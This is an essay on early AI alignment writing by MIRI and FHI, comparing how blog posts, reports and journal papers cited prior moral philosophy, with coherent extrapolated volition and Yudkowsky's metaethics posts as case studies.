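# Blog posts, reports and journal papers in early AI alignment research, and how each treated prior work

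## The two institutes, where they published, and how the question can be tested

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people want it to. Much of the early writing on it came from two small research groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Their members wrote blog posts, essays for their own websites, self-published reports, book chapters and journal papers, and they often published the same idea in several of these forms. Critics say this early work reinvented moral philosophy without citing it, and some blame the habit of publishing on blogs. The documents survive, so readers can check what each one cites and which earlier arguments its author answers.

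### MIRI and FHI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He meant it to speed up the arrival of AI, but later came to believe that a machine much more intelligent than people could endanger them. From 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff worked mainly on that danger. It took its present name in January 2013. MIRI lived on donations and belonged to no university, so no department or appointment panel asked its researchers for journal papers. It also had little academic standing. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute, the interviewer doubted that it had the right team and saw "little in the way of achievements that I'd call 'impressive'".

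FHI, by contrast, began inside a university. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics, founded it in 2005 in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, had just given the university more than £70 million, and FHI's small share paid for a few people for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history written after the institute closed, Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, recalls that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible". Members of the wider faculty sat on the panels that chose new staff, which favoured candidates whose work other academics could follow. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the group produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles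 and book chapters. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's own questions. Bostrom had complained on the forum LessWrong that without unrestricted money "we have to chase academic funding pots".

FHI's papers did not win over the philosophy faculty. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough also reports that the pressure on FHI staff to publish in the traditional way fell over time. MIRI moved in the opposite direction. It began without academic constraints and chose to take some on when it decided, in 2011 and 2012, to write academic papers.

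Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) compares the two institutes in the years just before that decision, to help him choose which to donate to (SIAI is MIRI's old initials). Their budgets were similar, with MIRI taking in $628,000 in 2009 and FHI having about $711,000 for the year from October 2008. Each had only a handful of paid staff. FHI highlighted 22 journal articles from the period, with 59 citations between them on Google Scholar, 39 of them to a single paper on cognitive enhancement. Its staff had also written 34 book chapters. MIRI listed 15 papers, with one citation between them, but over the same years Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a series of blog essays that runs to about a million words. Money and headcount can't explain this difference. What the staff had to do to keep their jobs may be a better explanation, at least for where they published. A count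 of papers can't show how they treated earlier work.

### The outlets

| Outlet | In use from | Who decided what appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing lists, such as that of the Extropians | 1990s | Mostly the author |
| Academic journals | 1998 at the latest (Bostrom, before FHI opened) | Editors and referees |
| Essays on MIRI's own website | 2001 | MIRI |
| Overcoming Bias, a group blog | November 2006 | An editor, who chose the contributors |
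| Edited academic volumes | July 2007 at the latest (FHI's first book chapters) | The volume's editors |
| FHI's technical reports | 2008 | FHI |
| LessWrong, a forum | Early 2009 | Registered users, with readers voting |

The Extropians were an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespan. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to it before either worked at FHI. MIRI's early essays include *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal about human values.

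A technical report looks like a paper, but the institute issues it without a journal's referees. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 of them, from a survey on global catastrophic risks in 2008 to Sandberg's history in 2024. FHI said it issued the series because some papers were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. If the reports engage less with earlier work than FHI's journal papers do, one possible reason is the lack of referees. Another is that FHI used the reports for its less mainstream topics, on which less earlier work existed.

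Academic work sometimes came before the blog posts. The draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter for a volume that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press, is dated 31 August 2006, almost three months before Overcoming Bias opened. This order helps test the question because authors tend to read more as they get older, and a late journal paper may cite more than an early blog post for that reason alone. Where the academic chapter came first, growing knowledge cannot explain why the later posts cite less prior work, if they do.

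### FHI and Overcoming Bias

People from both institutes wrote for Overcoming Bias, so their writing can be compared in the same format, with only the author changing. FHI's role in the blog therefore matters. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from the week of the launch, called the blog part of FHI and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among its founders, along with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Hanson was more careful in the blog's opening post. He wrote that FHI "brought" the forum to its readers, but that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed the opinions in it, and that each author kept the copyright. He asked would-be contributors to send him a thoughtful essay but did not ask for references. The editors would choose who could post and would moderate the posts.

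Hanson became a research associate of FHI at about the time he started blogging at Overcoming Bias. The position was unpaid, according to the researcher Carl Shulman, who described FHI's contribution to the successor forum, LessWrong, as "primarily endorsement, a link, and Robin Hanson's writing" in a comment under Sotala's post. The bloggers later stated on Overcoming Bias's *About* page that none of the organisations listed as supporters had paid them to blog. Sandberg lists the blog as outreach, alongside FHI's academic research. So FHI lent the blog its name and standing, and an FHI associate ran it, but nobody at FHI refereed it. Bostrom's posts went up under the same rules as Yudkowsky's, which is all the comparison requires.

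The comparison is still lopsided, because Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts on Overcoming Bias, and Bostrom contributed far less. A few dozen people wrote for the blog in all. Yudkowsky's posts were moved to LessWrong in 2009 and became its first material. A commenter on the blog's opening post, who evidently knew the roster, counted at least four professional philosophers among the contributors. So if the posts lacked references to philosophy, the reason cannot be that no contributor knew the field.

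### The charge

Early alignment writers asked what a powerful machine ought to want, whose wishes it should respect, and how it should act when moral theories disagree. Moral philosophers had worked on these questions, or closely related ones, for decades. The charge is that the alignment writers reached similar positions and presented them as new, in their own vocabulary, without mentioning the philosophers. A natural example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which resembles older ethical theories that define the good by the wishes of an idealised observer or adviser.

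This charge combines three different faults. An author may not have read the earlier work, may have read it and left it out, or may have cited it without answering it, so that readers learn that an objection exists but not whether it defeats the proposal. The first two look the same on the page because the citation is missing in both cases, and telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a draft, a letter or an admission. Blogs have an advantage here because the exchange stays public when a reader points out a precedent under a post, whereas when a referee points one out in a journal paper, the author adds the reference and the public never learns that it was missing.

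### Three explanations and what they predict

The *format explanation* is that researchers didn't search the literature because they were writing blog posts. No referee asks a blogger for a search, readers don't expect one, and a post takes an evening to write. If this explanation is right, the same people would do the search under a journal's rules.

According to the *visibility explanation*, the neglect of prior work comes from how an author works. Some people prefer to derive everything from scratch and look up the literature late or never, wherever they publish. Informal publishing only makes this habit easier to see.

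The *selection explanation* is that a third factor leads to both blogging and the neglect of prior work. Writers who lack academic training or distrust academia will tend to avoid journals and skip the literature. Blog posts would then neglect prior work more often even if blogging itself didn't cause the neglect.

In three situations these explanations come apart. "Engagement" in the table means stating what earlier work claims and answering it.

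| | One author moves from blog to journal | Two authors share a blog | An institute begins to ask for academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Engagement rises, and drops again when the author returns to the blog | Both neglect earlier work to much the same degree | Engagement rises across the existing staff, and soon |
| Visibility | References multiply, but the closest earlier work still gets no answer | They differ, and they differ in the same way in their journal papers | References multiply; engagement waits for a change of habits |
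| Selection | Little changes, and few of the neglectful make the move at all | They differ in line with their training and their attitude to academia | Engagement rises through new recruits and co-authors |

The visibility and selection explanations are hard to tell apart in a single author, since under both the author has the same fault in every outlet. They differ on who chooses to blog. A well-trained philosopher who publishes in good journals and still passes over the closest earlier work would fit the visibility explanation and count against the selection explanation. The selection explanation would be supported if, among many writers, those with the least academic training both blog the most and cite the least. With two institutes and a few prolific authors, the sample is small, and such a pattern could easily be a coincidence.

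Journals also reject papers, which makes the best evidence for the format explanation harder to interpret. If referees rejected every manuscript that ignored the literature, published papers would treat prior work far better than blog posts do, even if no author ever changed a habit. To tell whether the format changed how authors wrote, one has to follow the same idea by the same author through its several versions, including those that never reached a journal.

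More than one explanation may well be right, each for a different fault. A journal's rules, for example, might lead an author to cite a predecessor without leading them to engage with the predecessor's arguments. A single score for "how well a document treats earlier work" would therefore hide which explanation accounts for which fault.

### Four measures

Four things can be recorded for any document, whatever its format:

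- the number of references, with a link to another text counting as one;
- the share of those references that come from outside the two institutes and their forums;
- whether the author names the nearest precedent, meaning the earlier published work whose position is closest to the document's own;
- whether the author engages with that precedent.

An invented case shows how they work. A blogger argues that a robot should break a useful rule whenever breaking it would do more good, because obeying it in such a case would be worshipping the rule. The nearest precedent is a 1956 paper in which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of this "rule worship". The post has four links, three of them to the blogger's own forum. A year later the blogger turns it into a workshop paper with 24 references, where Smart appears in a string of names at the end of a sentence. The later journal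 version has only ten references, but in one paragraph the author explains Smart's argument, gives the usual reply (that agents who feel free to break rules will misjudge when to do so), and says why that reply fails for a robot.

| | Blog post | Workshop paper | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Share from outside | 1 of 4 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Names Smart | No | Yes | Yes |
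| Engages with Smart | No | No | Yes |

The workshop paper does best on both counts, but its author did no more with Smart's argument than the blogger did. A long reference list doesn't prove engagement with prior work. The author may have read widely, a referee may have asked for more names, or the format may simply require a list. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might overtake people, and MIRI later hosted a book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala that collects the posts with some later pieces. The book has a bibliography, which starts on page 715, while a blog post has none no matter what its author has read, so comparing the number of entries would mostly measure the difference in format.

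Citation norms differ between academic genres too. A short proof in mathematical logic may need only a handful of references, while a survey chapter may need a hundred, and neither number is much evidence of the author's diligence. The raw counts are therefore most useful for comparing documents of one genre, or successive versions of one idea. The questions about the nearest precedent work better across genres, but they require a judgement about which earlier work is nearest, and a well-read critic can find a forerunner for almost anything. To be fair to the author, the precedent should hold substantially the same position, and a search at the time should have been able to find it.

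## One proposal about human values in a web essay, a book chapter and a monograph

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do once its makers can reliably give it a goal. It should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky published the idea on MIRI's website in 2004. Other writers took it up in a MIRI report in 2010, in a chapter of an academic volume in 2012 and in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The core idea stayed the same in all these versions, so comparing them helps show how the type of outlet affected the references.

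### Fred, the boxes and the diamond

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and still hands over box A has followed the request without helping Fred. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. To extrapolate a volition is to predict what somebody would choose after a change of this kind.

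A case with one missing fact is easy. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder a man called Steve. He justifies this by saying that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. In its model, the AI changes Fred's character as well as his information, guided by Fred's own wish to be a better person. Yudkowsky's formula covers both cases by having the AI work out what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, quicker minds and the characters we would like to have, and if we "had grown up farther together".

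The word "coherent" refers to the step from Fred to everyone. The AI extrapolates the wishes of all living people and acts only where those extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI also gives less weight to wishes that would be hard to explain to the person's present self, and these count more as vetoes than as orders. If our distant future selves seem likely to prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI should stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. Where its predictions are too uncertain or contradictory, it should shut down or call a programmer. The procedure is only a starting point, and if people would on reflection want something else, the AI should replace itself with that.

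### What moral philosophers had already proposed

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine every experience involved, and has no stake in the outcome. The same observer sets the standard for everybody. This is an *ideal observer theory*, and it is the less similar to CEV of the two related theories.

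*Ideal advisor theories*, also known as full information or ideal preference theories, replace the judge with a better-informed version of the person concerned. Richard Brandt, in 1979, counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in 1986, held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are good for him. Fred's case is the same, with box A in place of the milk.

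Two later theories are similar to other parts of Yudkowsky's formula. David Lewis argued in 1989 that a value is something we would want to want if we imagined it as fully as possible, which resembles Yudkowsky's use of Fred's wish to be free of his hatred. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that what people have reason to do depends on what their fully rational selves would want them to do, and that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. Yudkowsky's AI likewise acts only where extrapolated people agree, and he accepts that they may agree on nothing.

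John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* fits either kind of theory. People adjust both their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two support each other. CEV can be read as a proposal to have a machine predict where this process would end.

Railton's theory is the nearest precedent for the individual half of CEV. The match is looser for the collective half, although Smith's convergence serves much of the purpose of Yudkowsky's coherence. The philosophers were explaining what goodness or reasons consist in, not specifying a goal for a machine, so they did not need Yudkowsky's rules for unreliable predictions or his "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off. Although those parts were new, the central idea was already in work that a search in 2004 could have found. The youngest of these theories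 was ten years old, and all of them had been published by academic presses or journals. However, a search for "volition" would not have led straight to "full information accounts".

The search would also have turned up two well-known attacks, both in the journal *Ethics*. In 1994, David Sobel asked how an ideal advisor could learn enough to compare all the lives a person might lead. Some lives can only be known by living them, but somebody who tries a monk's life and then a trader's will experience the trader's life as a former monk, and the opposite order might produce the opposite verdict. Wiping the advisor's memory between lives only postpones the problem, since the advisor must still recall all the lives and compare them from one standpoint. The advisor's views may also change as it learns, so that one person has many advisors who disagree. And an advisor used to perfection might conclude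 that the limited person it advises would be better off dead. In 1995, Connie Rosati doubted that one person could take in all these points of view. She added that someone who had changed so much might have no authority to tell the original person what is good for them.

### The 2004 essay

The essay is 37 pages long in MIRI's later PDF and has no reference list. Apart from two links that identify a reader who sent in questions, Yudkowsky links to only four texts, two on the institute's website and two on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI where he set the rules. He links to no outside work and names no moral philosopher. He does credit Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him thinking about AI in terms of volition. So he was willing to acknowledge a source, and most likely he did not know the philosophers or did not see that they were relevant.

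He writes that he has seen no other proposal for AI morality that allows for the programmers being wrong about morality, and this may well have been true of proposals about AI. He does not claim to be the first to think of idealising people's preferences, but a reader who didn't know the field could not have told which parts were his own.

The essay appeared in May 2004, two and a half years before Overcoming Bias opened and almost five before LessWrong, so blogging can't explain its lack of references. The absence of referees might, since any referee from an ethics journal would probably have mentioned Railton or Smith. Yudkowsky did have critical readers, and he answers ten of their questions at the end. They ask whether a majority could crush a minority, whether a detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person, and how accurate the extrapolation has to be. In the questions he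 prints, no reader mentions an earlier theory. These readers had the chance to do a referee's job, but they lacked knowledge of the subject.

The part of the format explanation that rests on speed fits badly, because a 37-page text with replies to objections takes more than an evening to write. A more plausible version is that the text was provisional. Yudkowsky expected it to be out of date within weeks, then reported that it was out of date after two days, and warned that in 2005 he might scrap CEV altogether. An author who considers a text provisional has little reason to survey the literature for it, and only someone who can publish without anyone's approval can release such a text.

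His remarks about moral philosophy suggest another cause, which would have applied wherever he published. He thought that designing a framework for an AI's goals that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity was harder than choosing a good goal. Arguing about morality, he writes, is "so much fun that most people prefer it to actually accomplishing anything". To discourage it on the SL4 list, he asked for a donation to the institute from anyone who wanted to speculate about what CEV would decide: $10 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass until superhuman AI arrived. Pointing out a problem was free. Someone with this attitude would see ethics journals as more of the same distraction. He also recalls that in his earlier work he made up names for mathematical ideas because he didn't know the standard ones.

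Writers in another informal outlet treated prior work differently. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article in the general magazine *Philosophy Now*, says that Rawls's reflective equilibrium inspired its method and cites the paper that the idea came from. The team was trying to derive ethical principles with the help of a computer, and one member was a professional ethicist. The comparison suggests that training mattered more than the outlet, as the selection explanation predicts, though the magazine's editing and its focus on philosophy may also have played a part.

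Yudkowsky found some of the objections independently. He asks whether today's Fred would recognise a future Fred who had learned much and rejected many of his old beliefs, which is close to Rosati's worry about authority. His rule that remote selves may veto but hardly command is a practical answer that the philosophers had not given. He offers very little on Sobel's problem of comparing lives. He would let the AI try two orders of evaluation to find agreement between people, but he doesn't ask what to do if one person's verdict depends on the order.

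### A report, a wiki entry and a Springer chapter

The first restatement aimed at researchers was a MIRI report with the same main title, Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010). It places the proposal in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral behaviour into computers. In the abstract, Tarleton credits Yudkowsky and compares CEV with other ways of making artificial moral agents, citing "Wallach & Collin 2007", apparently a slip for Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. He does not mention theories of what is good for a person there, though an abstract has room for only the main comparison.

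The LessWrong Wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* retells the story of Fred and recommends eight further texts, all from MIRI, LessWrong or personal blogs. Some are critical, but a reader would not learn from the list that philosophers had debated similar theories for decades.

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote the chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) for a Springer volume, when MIRI had decided to produce more academic work. They spend most of the chapter explaining why simpler goals would fail. They imagine a genie with unlimited power that enforces any moral theory to the letter. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever. It could satisfy human desires by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people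 don't know their own motives and that human values are too complicated to write down.

They then turn to people who want to have different wants, such as a woman who wants cake but wishes she didn't. They suggest that an AI should perhaps follow the values we would have if we knew more and could shape our own desires, once those values had reached reflective equilibrium. They note that philosophers call such theories "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, and list seven works, by Brandt, Railton, Lewis, Smith and others. They then introduce CEV, which Yudkowsky had already suggested for machines, as an application of this known kind of theory. This is a fair correction of the record.

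One of the seven works that Muehlhauser and Helm cite as describing the family is Sobel's 1994 paper, which raised the objections about comparing lives. They don't mention that Sobel was attacking the family, so a newcomer would take him for a supporter. Later they ask how far people's values would converge after extrapolation and cite another paper by Sobel, who had argued against Smith on this point. They don't report that argument either, although a few paragraphs earlier they list convergence as a possible advantage of their approach. They also raise their other open questions without giving the arguments behind them. For example, they call the "grown up farther together" part of Yudkowsky's formula "especially vulnerable" but don't explain why.

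| | 2004 essay | Wiki entry | 2012 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 4 | 8 | 186 |
| Share from outside | None | At most 1 of 8 | About 167 of 186 (90%) |
| Names ideal advisor theories | No | No | Yes |
| Engages with them | No | No | No |

The last row needs some qualification, because Muehlhauser and Helm do state what ideal preference theories claim and give six reasons why such theories suit an AI. They cite objections to these theories but neither describe nor answer them. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because the chapter gives some 200 words to a quoted anecdote about a neural network that failed to recognise tanks. Its 186 references include nothing by Firth, Rawls or Rosati, although the chapter cites Norman Daniels, a leading authority on Rawls's method.

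The book chapter relates CEV to a family of existing theories in moral philosophy but leaves its content unchanged, quoting Yudkowsky's formula almost word for word. Its one detailed suggestion for further research comes from neuroscience. The brain seems to have both a deliberate system for valuing things and a cruder one that repeats whatever worked before. A person's inconsistent choices might come from the cruder system, in which case researchers could try to extract a consistent set of values from the deliberate one.

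Referees may not have prompted the chapter's use of the name "ideal preference theories" either. *Singularity and Machine Ethics*, an abstract for the volume that went online in November 2011, already ends by recommending these theories in nearly the same words as the published version. Muehlhauser and Helm thank anonymous reviewers for their comments, but unless those reviewers had read the chapter by then, the two had made the connection to these theories without prompting. They knew that an academic audience would expect it, so the format still influenced them, though more weakly.

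### Sobel's objections on LessWrong

The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answered Sobel. Luke Muehlhauser, the first author of the Springer chapter, wrote it with the LessWrong user crazy88. It examines whether the objections to ideal advisor theories also defeat CEV. MIRI had put a citable version on its website by May 2013. The post had no referees, and its authors call it "not a particularly ambitious post", but it sets out Sobel's objections, which the refereed chapter had not done.

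The format explanation does not easily account for this order of events, because Muehlhauser treated the philosophers more thoroughly in the forum post than he had in the academic chapter. In its defence, the post covered only this topic, while the chapter had to cover many, and Muehlhauser had more time to read before writing the post. Even so, the first reply from someone at MIRI to the philosophers on this subject appeared on the forum.

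The post's main reply is that CEV is "an epistemic rather than a metaphysical proposal". An ideal advisor theory is an account of what a person's good *is*, so it is false if the notion of a perfectly informed advisor turns out to be incoherent. CEV, on this reading, is only a way to find out roughly what is good, and a rough method can work even if no perfect version of it could exist. This answers the worry that no mind could hold every point of view at once, but it is a weaker reply to the other objections. If the order of experiences changes the verdict, or the advisor recommends death, the method still gives bad advice. One commenter made the same point, that some of the criticisms may carry over to CEV.

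A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky because his example features a heroin-addicted "Eliezer", then answered Sobel's objections one at a time. He argued that the AI could consult as many disagreeing advisors as its hardware can model and settle their differences through a "parliament", Bostrom's idea in which delegates for the different views bargain and vote. He said that lost memories would not be a problem because the model never forgets. He suggested that the suicidal advisor suffers from a human bias, since people feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, and a perfected advisor would therefore see ordinary life as an enormous loss. This bias already makes people's preferences inconsistent, so the AI would have to remove it anyway, and the corrected advisor would see each improvement in the person's life as a gain.

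He was less successful on the comparison of lives, as he admitted. He doubted that the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it, because a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea. So he thought the AI should use his present values to judge his possible futures, without taking on the desires he would have in them. But he wrote that this doesn't so much answer the objection as "pack it into" the unsolved problem of how to build such a judge. He engaged fully with the objection and stated what remained open, but he did so eight years after the essay, in a comment thread, after other people had brought the philosophers' arguments to his forum.

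The visibility explanation predicts most of this sequence. References multiplied when CEV moved into an academic volume, and nobody answered the nearest precedent until Muehlhauser took an interest in it. The selection explanation also accounts for part of the sequence, because Muehlhauser had joined MIRI only in 2011. Neither explanation predicts that he would answer Sobel on the forum first.

### *Superintelligence* and the later versions

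Bostrom discusses CEV in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press). He quotes Yudkowsky's formula and says that many of the ideas behind it have antecedents in the philosophical literature. He gives ideal observer theories as an example and explains in one sentence what they claim. He says CEV differs because its supporters can treat it as a useful way to approximate whatever is valuable, and need not believe that value depends on what an extrapolated humanity would prefer. The book has one bibliography for all its chapters, so a reference count would be of little use for this one. He does name a precedent and engage with it briefly, but the main text discusses the impartial observer and omits the better-informed self, who is closer to Fred.

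Bostrom draws the same distinction that Muehlhauser and his co-author had drawn on LessWrong, and it leaves the same objections unanswered. The formula did not change between 2004 and 2014, but its presentation improved greatly. A reader of *Superintelligence* learns at once that the idea has a history, and gets a clearer account of what accepting it entails.

Yudkowsky's later position makes the distinction harder to rely on. On Arbital, a wiki where he restated many of his ideas, he split the proposal in two. One page presents CEV as a goal for an AI. The other, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, defends the view that when people ask what is right, they are asking what their own extrapolated minds would conclude. This is a claim about what rightness is, so the objections to ideal advisor theories apply to it fully. The page names the closest antecedents in a single sentence: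 the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Nelson Goodman, the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Railton, and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. He doesn't say where he differs from them, though he does reply at some length to G. E. Moore's open question argument, a classic objection to any definition of "good". So by then he knew the field and could discuss it without a journal asking him to, but he still only mentioned the closest precedents.

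The substance of CEV did eventually change, under pressure from online commenters. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered what would happen if most people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be selfish, and refused to tamper with the procedure to prevent it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a safeguard in which the AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes, then checks whether the project's contributors would approve the result, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they would not, it tries again without the people who would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If that fails too, it shuts down. A commenter on that page had complained that giving equal weight to everyone now alive was arbitrary, and the reply pointed to newly added sections on selfish majorities and on whom to include.

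In 2023 Yudkowsky added another correction, about the parliament he had recommended in reply to Sobel. The critic Thomas Cederborg had noticed a problem with having the delegates bargain under the threat that, if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random becomes dictator. If 1% of the delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good, then the draw carries an expected harm to the others of 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as the best future is worth to them. They would therefore give up nearly everything to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepted this as sufficient reason not to let the bargaining start from a random dictator. His reply to Sobel may survive, because a parliament of one person's possible advisors is unlikely to contain such delegates, but a parliament of all humanity could contain them.

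## Yudkowsky's blog posts compared with his book chapters

Several authors restated CEV, so when a later version treated philosophy better, the cause could have been the new author or the new outlet. Yudkowsky's writing allows a cleaner test because the author stays the same. Between 2006 and 2011 he wrote hundreds of blog posts, a conference paper and two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the Oxford volume that Bostrom co-edited. If blogging caused the neglect, the chapters and the paper should treat earlier work better than his posts on the same subjects do. But his treatment of earlier work depended more on the subject than on the outlet.

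### Psychology and ethics

Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases, drafted in August 2006, surveys experiments on how people misjudge risks. In one, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups answered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the number of birds hardly mattered. Yudkowsky cites sources for this and dozens of other findings, and nearly all his references come from outside MIRI and FHI. In 2007 he described the bird experiment again in a post on Overcoming Bias and cited the source there too, although the post wasn't refereed. He was reusing his own chapter, so he already had the reference. The post therefore shows that he didn't drop citations just because he was blogging, but not how much he would have looked up for a blog post.

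In his other chapter in the volume, Yudkowsky argues a case of his own, that people misjudge AI because they imagine it as a kind of human, and he supports it with work by evolutionary psychologists and AI researchers. He had taught himself these subjects, and he still cited sources. This counts against the idea that the difference lies between surveying a field and arguing a case, because a survey has to cite the experiments it reports while a philosophical argument can stand without sources. He does not cite moral philosophers in the chapter, but he had less occasion to, since it says little about which goals an AI should have.

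### *The Meaning of Right*

Yudkowsky wrote about ethics at length on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Metaethics Sequence*, the main series ran from 20 June to 22 August. Metaethics asks what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true. He gave his answer on 29 July in *The Meaning of Right* (2008).

Yudkowsky begins with a child strapped to a railway track. A switch stops the train, a string flips the switch, and a button pulls the string. If it is right to save the child, then it is right to flip the switch, and so to pull the string and press the button. Rightness passes backward from a result to the actions that bring it about. Yudkowsky then describes a simple planning program that works the same way. It works forward from the actions open to it, labelling every situation it could reach, and backward from the situations in which the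 child lives, labelling everything that leads to them. When the two sets of labels meet, the program has a plan, which it carries out. Yudkowsky proposes that the human feeling of "should" is what the backward labelling is like for the person whose brain is doing it.

In the program, "should" stands only for the child living. For a person, it stands for an enormous calculation that covers who survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. The calculation also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. Nobody could write it down in full. Yudkowsky treats it as fixed. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because by "right" he means the calculation he uses now, not the one he would use after taking the pill.

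Yudkowsky also answers Moore's open question argument, which holds that whatever is offered as a definition of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether it is good. He replies that the big calculation and the word "right" refer to the same thing, so asking whether the calculation is right is like asking whether A equals A. He thinks the question seems open only because nobody can spell the calculation out.

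The nearest precedent for Yudkowsky's account of rightness is the *moral functionalism* of the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, developed in the 1990s. They hold that ordinary moral beliefs form a network, in which claims about harm, fairness and blame support one another. "Right" refers to whatever property fits the word's place in that network once people have argued it through, a stage Jackson calls mature folk morality. On both accounts, rightness is a matter of ordinary fact that nobody can yet state in full, and people get closer to stating it by arguing.

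Yudkowsky's pill example also has a precedent. In his 1989 paper on value, David Lewis considered defining "value" by the desires people actually have, so that a change in their desires would not change what is valuable. He suspected that this only makes it harder to express the worry that value depends on people's desires. After all, people with different desires could define the word by theirs.

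Yudkowsky mentions neither precedent. He names eleven of his own earlier posts and, from other writers, only Moore's argument and George Polya's *How to Solve It*, a book on solving mathematical problems. He did better here than in the 2004 essay, since he knew one classic argument in metaethics and answered it. But every theory of this type has to answer Moore, and Jackson and Pettit had already built one and defended it against critics.

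His readers found some of the gaps themselves. Hanson asked what it means for an argument to "sway" us. If it moves us to act, then morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. If it only gets us to agree that an act is moral, Yudkowsky still has to explain what we are agreeing to. Another commenter imagined Bob, whose calculation comes down to satisfying preferences, and Sally, whose calculation tests whether every rational agent could will the same rule. If both are fully informed and still disagree, they mean different things by "right", and Yudkowsky has no obvious way to call either mistaken. He had written only that there is "much cause to hope" for overlap between people. Smith's 1994 book and Sobel's criticism of it had dealt with the same difficulty. A third commenter thought the post merely restated two standard positions "in more sciencey terms", without choosing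 whether an idealised human calculation or each person's own settles what is right.

Hanson had also asked for a summary. Yudkowsky replied that he thought it wiser to write first, because "otherwise I am never quite sure what there is to summarize". A writer who finds out what he thinks by writing can't look up the precedents before he starts, but he can before he publishes. Yudkowsky published his first draft on the blog. Researchers writing for journals often write first too, but they search the literature before anyone else sees the argument.

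### The conference paper

In 2011 Yudkowsky published a six-page paper on the same subject, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, in the proceedings of an academic conference on artificial general intelligence. He argues that no simple goal would make a powerful AI safe, and that its makers should have it learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection. Two of the paper's nine references can be counted as internal: Tarleton's MIRI report on CEV, and an email from the AI researcher Bill Hibbard to SL4, Yudkowsky's old mailing list. The other seven come from outside, and include a website of anecdotes about people's mistakes with computers. Only one is a work of moral philosophy, the second edition of William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (1973).

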